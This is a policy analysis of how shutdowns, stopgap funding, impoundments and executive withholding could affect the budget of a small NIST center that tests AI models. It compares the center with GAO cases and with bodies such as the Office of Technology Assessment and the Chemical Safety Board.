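The act allows some people to keep working without immediate pay, mainly to protect human life or property. The danger has to be imminent, so an agency cannot keep an office open just because its work is useful. Employees whose salaries come from money that has not lapsed can also keep working. Everyone else must stop and may not volunteer, because the act generally forbids agencies to accept unpaid work. Even answering a developer's email could be a violation for a furloughed engineer.

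Most of the Center's work would not qualify as an emergency. A planned evaluation of a Chinese model can wait a month without putting anyone in immediate danger. NIST would have a better case for keeping a few specialists at work if a developer had just found that its model could break into hospital computers, but it would still need to show that those specialists were necessary to deal with the threat.

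NIST had to suspend most of its research during the funding lapse from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Congress passed three of the 12 regular appropriations bills for 2026 with the law that reopened the government. NIST's bill was among the other nine, for which Congress provided only stopgap funding to January 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025).

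The Center may have had a legal way to stay open during the 43-day shutdown. NIST ended fiscal 2025 with about $12.8 million of that year's AI money uncommitted, and the money did not expire. At $11 million a year, running the Center for 43 days would have cost about $1.3 million, or about a tenth of that balance. OMB would have had to release the old money for use in the new fiscal year, and NIST would have had to choose the Center over other AI work awaiting the same funds. It is unclear whether they did this, or how many of the Center's staff worked during the shutdown.

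Furloughed federal employees received back pay after the shutdown, so the government paid them for 43 days, almost 12% of a year, in which they did no work. If institute staff were among them, a company that wanted its model tested before release in October would have had to wait for them to return or go ahead without the test.

The two lapses in 2026 did not affect the Center. *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, reports that the president signed NIST's full-year funding act on January 23. A week later, funding ran out for the agencies whose bills Congress had not finished. That lapse ended on February 3, and a longer one, from February 14 to April 30, affected only the Department of Homeland Security. If Congress misses the December 11 deadline, NIST will be among the agencies that close, and it may have much less AI money left over from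 earlier years than it did in 2025.

### GAO's evidence on delays

In 2009, GAO studied how stopgap funding affected six agencies in the departments of Justice, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. It reviewed their budgets and asked officials what they had done differently while waiting for full-year funding. The officials most often described repeated paperwork and delays, especially in hiring.

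The federal prison service, for example, delayed hiring, which made it harder to keep enough officers as the number of prisoners grew. It also signed a construction contract for a West Virginia prison late, and estimated that higher prices added about $5.4 million to the cost. The veterans' health service estimated that each month under a continuing resolution cost its medical centers more than $1 million in lost productivity and its central contracting office more than $140,000 in extra work. Staff had to issue or amend contracts each time Congress provided a few more weeks of funding.

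These numbers are useful examples, but they do not show what a typical agency loses. GAO chose the six agencies as case studies, and the estimates came from the agencies, which would prefer full-year funding. GAO also could not compare the same agency in the same year with and without a stopgap. Some of the delays might have happened anyway, since federal hiring is slow even without a stopgap.

Later GAO work suggests that agencies have learned to cope with stopgaps. In 2021 GAO found that the Defense Department had adopted routines for working under them, and in 2022 it reported similar habits at several civilian agencies. Officials now assume the year will begin with a stopgap. They schedule contracts and grants for later in the year, postpone spending that can wait, and do some hiring preparation before they know their final budget.

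This makes an ordinary stopgap much less disruptive than a shutdown, and the Center can use most of the same methods. It can write job advertisements now and make offers when the money arrives, and it can sign computing contracts that start small, with options to buy more. Because its money does not expire, it can avoid the year-end rush that the agencies GAO studied complained about, when they had to commit a full year's money in a few months.

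But an agency that adapts by planning every large contract for spring still has a slow autumn every year. That may be acceptable for a prison service that buys much the same things each year. The Center has less control over its calendar, because developers decide when to release new models. If a developer offers access in November to a model due for release in December, the Center has to test it with the staff and computers that last year's budget paid for.

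## Impoundment: when the executive withholds money

A full-year appropriation does not always reach an agency promptly. The president signed NIST's 2026 funding into law on January 23, but OMB released the laboratories' money a few weeks at a time until April 10. A department can also leave money unspent after OMB has released it. Either practice can be an impoundment, which is any executive action or inaction that keeps an agency from committing or spending appropriated money.

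### The Impoundment Control Act

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon had refused to spend billions of dollars on programs he opposed. The act rests on the premise that the president must use appropriated money unless a law allows him to hold it back. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, an online guide, describes two legal ways to withhold money, rescissions and deferrals. For either, the president must send Congress a "special message" with the amounts and reasons.

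In a rescission request, the president asks Congress to cancel money, for any reason, including dislike of the program. The executive may hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request, and must release it unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it in that time. Congress can therefore refuse by doing nothing. Long recesses don't count toward the 45 days, so the hold can last well over 45 calendar days. Once the money is released, the president cannot ask Congress to cancel it again.

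A deferral delays spending until the end of the fiscal year at the latest. The president may defer money to provide for contingencies, to capture savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows it. If cloud computing became cheaper, for example, OMB could defer the money the Center no longer needed, but it could not defer money because officials thought the Center was testing the wrong models.

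GAO also accepts a third kind of delay, the "programmatic delay", in which an agency is taking reasonable steps to run a program but cannot avoid spending late. This kind needs no message to Congress. The act does not say how fast agencies must spend, so GAO has to work out from the circumstances whether officials meant to withhold the money. According to *Department of Homeland Security* (2025), a GAO decision on disaster funds, GAO considers how much choice the law gives the agency, the purpose, length and timing of a pause, and what the agency did to resume spending.

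Policy reviews by a new administration are the hardest delays to classify. GAO wrote in *Department of Energy* (2025) that it had consistently treated reviews for policy purposes as improper. Yet it had accepted one from 2017, when the Energy Department checked awards by its advanced research agency, ARPA-E, against the new president's priorities. Officials reviewed the awards in turn between May and September and approved nearly all of them. In practice, GAO seems to tolerate a policy review that is quick and ends with the money being released, which leaves officials some room to briefly delay a program they dislike.

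### The dispute over presidential power

Russell Vought, the OMB director, and Mark Paoletta, OMB's general counsel, want the president to have much more freedom to withhold money. In 2024, Paoletta and colleagues at a think tank Vought had founded published a history of impoundments before the act. Supporters use this history to argue that Congress wrongly took away a power presidents had long exercised.

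On this view, an appropriation is a ceiling, and the president's constitutional job of executing the law includes deciding how much of it to use. Otherwise, a president who could run a program for less would have to waste the difference. The argument is strongest for defense and diplomacy, where the president has constitutional powers of his own.

The history gives the president limited support. Thomas Jefferson's 1803 delay in spending $50,000 on gunboats for the Mississippi is a favorite example, but a weak one, because Congress had authorized "not exceeding" 15 boats and so left the number to him. Protect Democracy's *The Myth of Presidential Impoundment Power* answers Paoletta's history and argues that the Constitution gives the power of the purse to Congress alone. A president who dislikes a spending bill can veto it, and Congress can override the veto. If he could sign the bill and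 then decline to spend the money, he would have a second veto that Congress could not override. The Supreme Court rejected something similar in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), when it struck down a law that let presidents cancel individual items after signing a bill.

The Supreme Court's main decision on impoundment, *Train v. City of New York* (1975), is narrow. In 1972 Congress passed a water pollution law over Nixon's veto, with up to $11 billion over two years for sewage treatment. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to distribute no more than $5 billion. New York City sued, and the Court ruled that the wording of the law required the agency to allot the full amount. The Court did not decide whether a president can ever have a constitutional power to withhold the money.

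A defender of impoundment can therefore say that *Train* binds the president only where Congress has firmly instructed him to spend. Congress gave no such instruction for NIST's laboratories, whose money is for "necessary expenses". But the 1974 act requires the president to get permission to withhold money even if no other law orders him to spend it. The executive's argument works only if the act is unconstitutional, which no court has held. For ordinary domestic programs, including most of NIST's work, the critics of impoundment have the stronger argument.

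### GAO's findings by type of conduct

GAO's guide lists ten recent decisions, most of them about actions in the first months of 2025. Four found a violation, four found none, and two had mixed findings, so GAO evidently does not object to every delay. The table groups the main cases by what the agency did and adds two that GAO decided on October 7, 2026.

| What the agency did | Program | Scale | Finding |
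|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled grants and stopped reviewing new ones | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $7.7 billion less committed in five months than a year earlier | Violation |
| Stopped payments, then cancelled signed grants | EPA community grants | Over $1.5 billion in grants | Violation |
| Held back new awards for a policy review | Energy Department school grants, 2025 money | About $83 million of $100 million uncommitted | Violation |
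| Laid off grant staff, then made fewer awards | Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | Lump sums for 2025 | Violation |
| Slowed payments, then resumed them | Head Start preschools | About 12 weeks | Violation |
| Withheld money that a law required it to pass on | Emergency food and shelter grants | $117 million appropriation for 2024 | Violation |
| Paused briefly, then released the money | Interior Department water recycling | 30 days | No violation |
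| Paid out slowly on projects lasting several years | Energy Department school grants, 2022–2024 money | 91% to 97% already committed | No violation |

*Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), one of several GAO decisions with that title, found that the department broke the law by delaying payments to Head Start preschools between January and April. Payments had apparently returned to their 2024 pace by the time GAO published the decision, but that did not excuse the earlier delay.

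The Interior Department had a better defense. In *Department of the Interior*, GAO accepted the department's pause because it was short, the law gave the department broad discretion, and the department said it would use all the money in time. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO* notes that officials had missed no legal deadline and that the program's authority ran until November 2026. For similar reasons, GAO cleared a short pause in conservation payments in *U.S. Department of Agriculture*.

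Head Start differs from these two cases partly because a preschool has to keep paying its teachers, whereas a month's delay matters little to a reservoir that will take years to build.

If a law requires an agency to spend money, the president cannot withhold it, even by sending Congress a message. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to pass its food and shelter money to a national board within 30 days. GAO found that FEMA had improperly withheld or taken back money from earlier years. FEMA was also very late with the notice that begins the grant process for the 2025 money, according to Hoptown Chronicle's *Watchdog agency says Trump violated law for sixth time*. But GAO cleared ten other FEMA programs in *Department of Homeland Security*, including grants for firefighters and port security.

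Signing an agreement does not put money out of reach either. In GAO's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, GAO treated the stopped payments and the cancelled grants as two separate violations. (It also found a violation at the federal museum and library agency, and none in layoffs at three Homeland Security oversight offices.)

### The National Institutes of Health

Among these cases, NIH is the research agency most like NIST, though it is far larger. It received over $46 billion for 2025, most of which it normally awards to universities, hospitals and other laboratories for medical research. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), dated August 5, examined two developments at NIH since January.

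President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity and "gender ideology", and NIH terminated more than 1,800 grants between February and June.

The other was a January 21 order from NIH's parent department telling its agencies to stop sending documents to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The law requires outside experts to review grant applications, and another law requires NIH to announce their meetings in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead. NIH published no such notices from January 22 to March 3, so it could not hold new meetings. Without those meetings it could not approve new grants, so the order stopped the money without requiring a change to the budget.

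GAO would normally have checked OMB's apportionments to see what NIH could spend, but OMB had removed them from its website. When GAO asked the department for them, the department replied that OMB had them, so GAO used a public database of federal awards instead. NIH committed $12.8 billion from February to June 2025, 38% less than the $20.6 billion it committed in the same months of 2024. From January to March, when the notices stopped, its new awards fell from $1.8 billion to $1.1 billion. New awards were also lower in every month from February to June than in the same month a year earlier.

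The department replied that the pause was over and that NIH had caught up. It had held or scheduled 837 review meetings between March 24 and June 30, 186 more than a year before. GAO was unconvinced because holding a meeting does not commit money and the department had given no figures for what NIH had committed.

GAO then compared NIH with ARPA-E, where the Energy Department had delayed awards but later made nearly all of them. NIH had cancelled grants outright and was still committing less money months after the pause. GAO also considered whether the NIH delay could have been accidental. In a 2010 case, it had excused a late payment between agencies because officials had been working out how to make it. At NIH, however, officials had deliberately stopped two steps in the agency's spending process. GAO took this as sufficient evidence of intent and noted that the executive has to justify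 a delay.

GAO could not check the database figures with NIH, and NIH still had almost two months of the fiscal year in which it might have caught up. The decision therefore establishes a delay, but not that researchers permanently lost $7.7 billion. The department could have resolved this by showing its accounts, but it chose not to.

In a separate lawsuit over the cancelled grants, a federal judge ruled on July 2 that the terminations violated the Administrative Procedure Act. On August 21 the Supreme Court let nearly $800 million in cuts go ahead while the case continued, according to fedbudgetguy's (2026) chronology of news reports, *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*.

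The Center awards few grants, but its spending depends on similar steps. A rule requiring a political appointee to approve every computing contract could stop that spending, just as the missing notices stopped NIH's.

### Pocket rescissions

In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires during the 45-day hold. To allow the full 45 days before September 30, a request has to reach Congress by August 16, even if Congress takes no break.

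On August 28, 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, in the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. Federal judge Amir Ali had ordered the administration to release money that was about to expire, but on September 26 the Supreme Court let it keep about $4 billion frozen. In an unsigned order, the Court found that the administration had made a strong argument that outside groups cannot sue under the Impoundment Control Act. It also gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. The Court did not decide whether a pocket rescission is legal, but the fiscal year ended four days later, so the administration had won for most practical purposes.

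Trump tried again on September 25, 2026, this time with domestic programs. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, reported that he sent the request five days before the fiscal year ended, when the House had left until after the November election. The request covered 11 accounts, and its targets included diversity programs and services for immigrants. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) put the total at $810 million.

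The act sets no deadline for the president's request to cancel money, which helps the administration. GAO accepts that he may send one at any time, but it concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that he still cannot hold the money until it expires, because the act requires the executive to release money that Congress has not cancelled. If a late request could cancel money by itself, the 45-day limit would be pointless. GAO's reading is more convincing, since Congress wrote the act to stop presidents from cancelling money alone.

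Several groups and six states sued. On September 30 Judge Jia Cobb temporarily kept $56 million for housing support, about 7% of the total, from expiring. Because the states relied on the Constitution and the appropriations acts as well as the Impoundment Control Act, they may be able to get around the Supreme Court's doubts about who can sue. Senate Republican leader John Thune said he expected the courts to have the final word. Democrats were trying to put tighter language in the 2027 spending bills.

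A pocket rescission would not work against the Center's regular money, because money in the STRS account does not expire. OMB's records confirm this by showing an "X" in the account's code where the years would otherwise appear. If Trump sent a request to cancel STRS money on September 25, the money would still be available after the 45 days, and he would have to release it unless Congress had agreed to the cut. Money the Center gets from other sources may be less safe. A Pentagon office that ordered a test with one-year money could lose that money before the Center had committed it.

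### Who can enforce the act

When GAO finds an impoundment that the president has not reported, it must tell Congress. GAO's report then has the same legal effect as the message the president should have sent. But GAO does not control the Treasury, and its decisions do not bind the executive. The money stays withheld until OMB or the agency releases it or a court orders them to.

The White House has simply dismissed GAO's findings, and in September 2025 Vought called GAO "something that shouldn't exist".

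Congress gave the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the power to sue in the federal district court in Washington to make the executive release money. The Comptroller General must first give Congress 25 days' notice, counted in the same way as the 45-day period. GAO has used this power only once, in 1975, over housing money, and dropped the case when the administration released the funds. It had not sued the Trump administration by October 2026.

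One reason is that GAO has no permanent head. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters that the acting head was understandably wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. On October 8, news reports said the White House was considering Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy at OMB, for the permanent job. If the Senate confirmed him, he would decide whether GAO sues the office he helped lead.

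A lawsuit would also be risky for GAO. The administration would probably cite *Bowsher v. Synar* and argue that an officer whom Congress can remove may not enforce the law against the executive. If GAO lost on that point, no one could reliably enforce the act, because the Supreme Court has suggested that private groups cannot.

Private groups and states can still sue under other laws, as the NIH researchers did, but they must show that withholding the money harms them. The Center would have trouble finding anyone who could show this, because it has few grantees and its employees would still receive their salaries. AI companies have no legal right to a free test of their models. The public might be less safe if the Center could not test a dangerous model, but a court would probably consider that injury too general to support a lawsuit. GAO is therefore almost the only plaintiff that could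 sue over the Center's money.

### How OMB released NIST's 2026 money

After Congress passes a full-year act, OMB's standing rules let agencies use a proportional share of the money for the first 30 days. By the end of that period, OMB is supposed to have approved a plan for the whole year. For NIST, OMB kept extending the temporary arrangement instead.

On February 21, OMB (2026) gave 16 Commerce Department funds, including STRS, another 15 days of money. In its next letter, on March 6, OMB gave 15 more days to the only three funds still on the list: STRS, NIST's construction account, and the main operating account of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. On March 20, it extended the same three accounts through April 10. On April 10, it approved the STRS money for the full year, 77 days after the president signed the act. All three accounts contained money for local projects,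 which may explain the delay, but OMB gave no reason in its letters.

The wait probably inconvenienced the Center without seriously disrupting its work. At $11 million a year, 15 days of funding is about $450,000, which is enough for salaries but not for a $2 million computing contract. NIST's laboratories together received almost $35 million for the same 15 days, so NIST could have covered such a contract if it considered it urgent. The April approval also assigned $513 million of the laboratories' $908 million, including money from earlier years, to the first half of the fiscal year. This was 57% of the total, so there is no sign that OMB kept the laboratories below their proportional share.

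It would be hard to call NIST's case an illegal impoundment. During Trump's first term, OMB blocked some foreign aid until three days after agencies had reported how much money they had left. CREW's *Letter to Congress Potential Impoundment Control Act Violations* (2025) recounts that GAO accepted the hold because it was brief and OMB wanted current figures before deciding what to release. NIST's case is easier to defend than the foreign aid hold because its money never stopped.

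Other science agencies fared worse that winter. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that NIH was still waiting for its money on February 27 and had made only about 30% as many new awards as usual by that point in the year. OMB had approved the National Science Foundation's money the week before. NASA also had its money, but with limits on spending for ten programs.

OMB can attach conditions that do more damage than a delay. OpenOMB's *Agency Operations and Award Management* shows one for the account that pays the National Science Foundation's running costs. The foundation could not use part of its money until ten business days after it sent OMB a detailed spend plan. Until then, it could pay only salaries and whatever the law required. Under a similar condition, the Center could keep paying its engineers but could not buy them new computing time.

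OMB put no such condition on STRS. The only footnote to the April approval sets aside up to 1% of the account for old bills. The March and June slides by Gates and Szakal both show NIST's own 2026 spend plan under executive branch review, but they do not establish a delay of several months. In both decks, the review is a box on a calendar of the whole budget year, next to events that had already happened, so the plan may not still have been waiting in June, or even in March. The slides do not give an end date for the review, but NIST could use its full-year money from April 10 regardless of when it ended.

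The April approval also lists $5.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund. An earlier approval, in OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, shows that the General Services Administration had transferred $5.7 million from the fund to NIST for a project called "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future". This makes it much more likely that the fund's money supported the Center's field of work, although the record does not name the Center.

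That money has its own line in the apportionment, so NIST cannot use it for atomic clocks. The Center has no line. The lack of one leaves the Center's share up to NIST, but it also makes the Center harder for OMB to single out. To hold back only the Center's money, OMB would have to write a new line or footnote, and the law requires it to publish its apportionments. (A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that OMB was violating that requirement.)

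### How far the act protects the Center

The Impoundment Control Act protects appropriations, and the Center's funding is only a small part of one. NIST can therefore take money from the Center without impounding anything, as long as it uses the money elsewhere in its laboratories.

GAO applied this principle in 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to end some of the Energy Department's fossil fuel research. Congress had funded the research with a lump sum, and no law required those particular projects. GAO let the department drop them because the money could go to other research the law allowed.

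Congress also used lump sums to fund grants at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a small research agency within the health department. In 2025 the department laid off the employees who handled the grants, and awards fell. Researchers sued, saying that the agency had needed staff from the Food and Drug Administration to help send out money it had already approved. Roll Call reported the administration's reply that the law did not require the agency to award grants, since its funding was a lump sum. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* rejected that defense in October 2026, concluding that an agency may choose how to use a lump sum but may not choose to leave it unused.

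The same reasoning gives fairly clear answers for most of what could happen to the Center.

| What might happen | Likely result under the act |
|---|---|
| NIST cuts the Center to $4 million and gives the other $7 million to quantum research | No impoundment, because NIST uses the money |
| NIST leaves the $7 million unspent because officials oppose AI testing | Impoundment, if GAO can show the reason |
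| A new engineer's security clearance takes eight months | Programmatic delay |
| OMB freezes laboratory money while it reviews NIST's priorities | Depends on how long the review lasts and whether NIST gets the money afterwards |
| The president asks Congress to cancel $11 million from STRS | Legal hold for 45 days of session, then release unless Congress agrees |

NIST left about 25% of its 2025 AI money uncommitted, but showing why would be difficult. That share looks suspicious next to the school grants case, where GAO thought leftovers of 3% to 9% were consistent with careful management. But NIST planned to catch up in 2026, which suggests it was late rather than unwilling. GAO would also probably look at the whole STRS account, where the balance was less unusual. The account began fiscal 2026 with $75.8 million in regular money left from earlier years, or about 9% of a year's laboratory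 funding.

Vacancies would be even harder to judge. GAO has considered whether slow hiring can be an impoundment, including in a 2020 decision about the Commerce Department. A small office might have five empty posts because private companies pay more, because NIST's personnel office is slow, or because officials have quietly decided not to fill them. Only the last is an impoundment, but the accounts would look the same in all three cases.

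The lack of an end date protects the Center's money less against a long hold than against a pocket rescission. The Energy Department's school money also had no end date, and GAO still found that holding it back for a policy review was illegal. But when money never expires, the executive has less reason to release it quickly, and a judge has less reason to act quickly. Judge Cobb could stop housing money from expiring at midnight. But if OMB froze NIST's money from October to June, the Center could recover all of it in July and still have missed nine months of new models.

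The administration has little reason to aim such a hold at the Center, since it wants to raise the Center's budget to $28 million. NIST's other laboratories are a more likely target. The president's 2027 request for them is $114.7 million below their 2026 funding, and if Congress refuses the cut, OMB could get much the same result by withholding the difference. GAO has already told the Energy Department that it may not withhold money in the hope that Congress will later cancel the funding. If OMB withheld the laboratories' money anyway, NIST would have to decide which laboratories got less, and it might well spare the Center because the White House supports the Center's expansion.

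## How other small federal bodies were cut, closed or saved

In June 2025 GAO found that the Trump administration had broken the Impoundment Control Act by shrinking the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small agency that mostly gives grants. Six weeks later GAO found no violation in layoffs aimed at almost everyone in three oversight offices of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Both decisions depended on whether the agency was still using its money.

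### The library institute

Congress gave the Institute of Museum and Library Services its own appropriation of $294.8 million for 2025. On March 14, 2025, President Trump ordered the institute to cut its work and staff to the minimum the law required. Its new acting director, Keith Sonderling, ended about 1,200 competitive grants and left about 100 in place. According to 21 state attorneys general who sued, the institute put 85% of its staff on leave.

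The institute never answered GAO's letters, so GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) relies on court filings, public spending data and a sworn statement by Sonderling in the states' lawsuit.

GAO first had to establish that the institute had withheld money. From Sonderling's figures it counted cuts of $78.5 million in grants, $4 million in contracts and $10.8 million a year in staff costs. That left $21.5 million, or 19%, of the $114.8 million that Congress had intended for everything except grants to state libraries. GAO has no numerical threshold for an impoundment, but it did not regard 19% as a reasonable attempt to carry out the appropriation. (It counted a full year of staff savings, although the cuts began halfway through the fiscal year. Counting half a year would raise the share to about 23%, which would hardly have saved the institute.)

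GAO then looked for a lawful explanation. It ruled out a programmatic delay because Sonderling had said that the institute made the cuts to follow the president's order. The institute had asked OMB to release less than Congress provided because it planned not to use the rest, so it was not moving the money to other work within its mission either. The president could have asked Congress to cancel the money but had not, so GAO found a violation.

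GAO separately concluded that the executive may not withhold the grants to state libraries at all, because a permanent law sets a formula for each state's share and directs that the institute "shall award" the money. The institute had terminated three states' grants for about a month and paid the other states only part of theirs.

In a case brought by states, a federal judge in Rhode Island ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services in May to bring back its staff and resume payments. In June, a judge in Washington refused a similar request from the American Library Association and a union because their claims might belong in a different court. The institute reinstated its grants that December, after the Rhode Island judge ruled for the states.

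### Three offices in a shared account

The three DHS offices investigate civil rights complaints, inspect immigration detention, and help people whose immigration applications have gone wrong. The department said the offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations", according to CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services*. In March 2025 the department proposed to eliminate 311 positions, which covered everyone in the offices except senior executives. The smallest office had a budget of $10.4 million, almost the same as the Center's.

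GAO again started by asking whether anyone had withheld money. In 1974 it had decided that cutting federal jobs is not automatically an impoundment. An agency may save on salaries if it spends the savings on something else the appropriation allows. The three offices share an account of about $363 million with the rest of DHS headquarters, and Congress did not divide that account in the law. DHS could therefore satisfy the act by continuing to spend the account as a whole.

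The evidence that DHS was still spending the offices' money was fairly thin. A DHS budget official swore that the offices were using their funds and that the department would spend the rest by the end of the year. The account's records were consistent with this, but they also cover many other activities. GAO could not establish whether the layoffs had saved any money or how many of the employees were still on paid leave. DHS had also ignored its questions. Government Executive's *Agency layoffs do not constitute illegal impoundments, GAO rules* (2025) reports that OMB had told GAO in May it would help with impoundment inquiries only when this did not interfere with the president's agenda. GAO had about 50 such inquiries open at the time.

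All three offices support officials whose posts and duties Congress created by statute, but this did not prevent the layoffs. DHS argued that the officials could do their duties with "leaner staffs", and GAO noted that Congress had set no minimum number of employees. GAO took no position on whether the layoffs broke other laws, a question raised in a lawsuit.

GAO treated the explanatory statements differently in the two cases, which is odd because both bodies got their 2025 money through an extension of the same 2024 act, and the same kind of statement divided it up. In the library case, GAO used the statement's table to work out what Congress had "directed" for each activity, but in the DHS case it said the statement's amounts for the three offices were not binding. The inconsistency probably made no difference, because the library institute planned to leave tens of millions of dollars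 unused however its appropriation was divided. But a lawyer for the Center should not read the library decision as proof that figures in an explanatory statement are enforceable.

### Which case the Center resembles

The Center is much closer to the DHS offices, and in some ways it has less protection than they had.

| | Library institute | DHS offices | The Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Its own appropriation | A headquarters account | NIST's STRS account |
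| Duties in a statute | Yes | Yes, for the official each office supports | None of its own |
| Amount it must spend by law | State grants, by formula | None | None |
| Lawful use for savings | Its own other programs | Anything the headquarters account covers | Anything NIST's laboratories do |

Under the DHS decision, NIST could lay off the Center's testers as long as it spent their salaries on other laboratory work. Even if NIST planned to leave the money unused, as the library institute did, it would have an easier defense than DHS or the institute, because its laboratory funds never expire and it could promise to spend them later. GAO could check DHS's promise at the end of the fiscal year, but it would have no obvious date on which to check NIST's.

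The bill to write the Center into law would do little to change this if it only gave the Center a name and a list of duties, because the three DHS officials had both.

An agency can also spend its money without doing the work. The Education Department began laying off about half of its civil rights office in March 2025. GAO calculates in *Department of Education* (2026) that the department may have paid up to $38 million in salaries and benefits through December to staff who were not working. That amount would fund the Center for more than three years.

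### A founding law without money

The DHS offices lost staff although their budgets stayed in place, whereas Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that created it.

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own adviser on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. By 1995 the office had about $22 million a year and around 140 permanent staff, and it hired outside specialists for individual studies. It had published some 750 reports and papers on subjects including acid rain and missile defense.

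Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 and promised to cut government, starting with Congress's own budget. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said its studies took too long, often more than a year, and that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, partly because of its skeptical reports on missile defense in the 1980s. The office had defenders in both parties, and one of them, Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glassmaker Corning, persuaded the House to keep it open with a smaller budget. The Senate refused. The final act provided about $3.6 million for an orderly closure. The office shut on September 29, 1995, and its remaining staff lost their jobs.

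Congress could close the office with a single line in a spending bill and without repealing the 1972 law, which it left in place. No one could accuse the executive of impoundment, because Congress itself had ended the funding.

The law behind the office survives, so in theory Congress could revive it just by appropriating money. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $6 million to restart it, but the money did not make it into law. GAO took on a similar function instead. It tried out technology assessments in 2002, and in 2019 it created a science and technology team that has since grown to more than 100 people. This is a substantial replacement, but it came more than two decades after the office closed, and the people who knew how to run the old office had long since found other work.

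If the Center's supporters could get only a founding statute or a secure appropriation, the appropriation would be worth more. The Center has operated for three years without a statute, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which had one, closed when it lost its funding.

### The board that presidents keep trying to close

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board also had no funding at first. Congress created it in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, but it did not open until January 1998, after Congress had funded it.

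Of the bodies in this section, the board does the work most like the Center's. It investigates accidents at chemical plants and recommends changes, but it cannot fine companies or write regulations. It has a budget of around $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. The White House argues that the board duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

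Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, replies that those agencies mainly ask whether a company broke existing rules, while the board asks why the accident happened. It can name worker fatigue or postponed maintenance as a cause even where no rule covers them. After a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the board blamed poor planning, poor communication and delayed maintenance. Congress created the board because it thought the regulators did not do this kind of investigation well, which weakens the argument that the board duplicates their work.

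Trump's first four budgets, for fiscal 2018 to 2021, all proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board. Congress funded it each time, at $11 million and then $12 million. He proposed closing it again for 2026 and 2027, but it was still sending out investigators in the spring of 2026, after a chemical leak in West Virginia killed two workers. Former board members and workers' advocates defended it, and they could point to eight investigations in that state since 2008.

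The board has its own appropriation, which helps explain this record. To close the board openly, the president has to persuade Congress to remove its heading from a spending act.

But a separate appropriation did not keep the board fully working. It is supposed to have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, but it had only one from May 2020 until early 2022. Investigations piled up, and the board did not clear the backlog until 2023. In 2018 its inspector general had warned that the repeated proposals to close it were making it harder to hire and keep staff. This is plausible, because an engineer with other offers has good reason to avoid an employer that the president tries to abolish every year, even if Congress has saved it every time.

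It would be wrong to blame the whole backlog on the budget proposals, since the board had long-running management disputes too. But a president can weaken a body by not nominating anyone to run it, and this costs nothing and needs no vote. The Center, with an acting head since July 2026, is exposed to the same problem. (Its head does not need Senate confirmation, so the administration could at least fix this faster.)

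### The manufacturing partnership

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership belongs to NIST, like the Center, and has almost everything that the Center's supporters could ask for. It dates from a 1988 law. Congress fixes its budget at $175 million in the text of the appropriations act. It also has friends everywhere, because it supports an organization in each state and Puerto Rico that advises small manufacturers. ("Local partners" below means these organizations.)

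The administration first tried to end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership through the budget. For 2026, NIST (2025) proposed eliminating the program's entire $175 million, which would have cut NIST's manufacturing account from $212 million to $37 million. Industrial Distribution's *President's 2027 Budget to Kill Manufacturing Extension Partnership, Shift Billions to Defense* notes that Trump had already proposed ending federal support in his first term. The House and Senate bills for 2026 both kept the full amount, and so did the final act.

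NIST slowed the program down without waiting for Congress to decide, according to a letter to NIST from Peters, Cantwell and more than two dozen other senators (2025). On April 1, 2025, NIST told ten local partners that it would not renew their funding, about $13 million in total, because it was moving money and staff toward fields such as AI and quantum science. Two weeks later it reversed the decision and funded the ten until the end of September. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the program "outdated" at a Senate hearing.

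That summer NIST used the terms of its awards to require 11 partners whose funding year began on July 1 to accept new conditions, including a plan to wind down the following year. Until they signed revised agreements, they could spend only one month of their funding. Several submitted revised agreements, but by mid-December NIST had not approved any. It also published the application notice for another group on December 4, more than six months late. The delay guaranteed a gap in funding after January 1.

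In October, during the shutdown, NIST told the program's federal employees that it was eliminating their positions. IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation* quotes NIST's explanation that the program was "not consistent with the Secretary's" priorities. Some local partners had already cut staff or left posts vacant while waiting for money.

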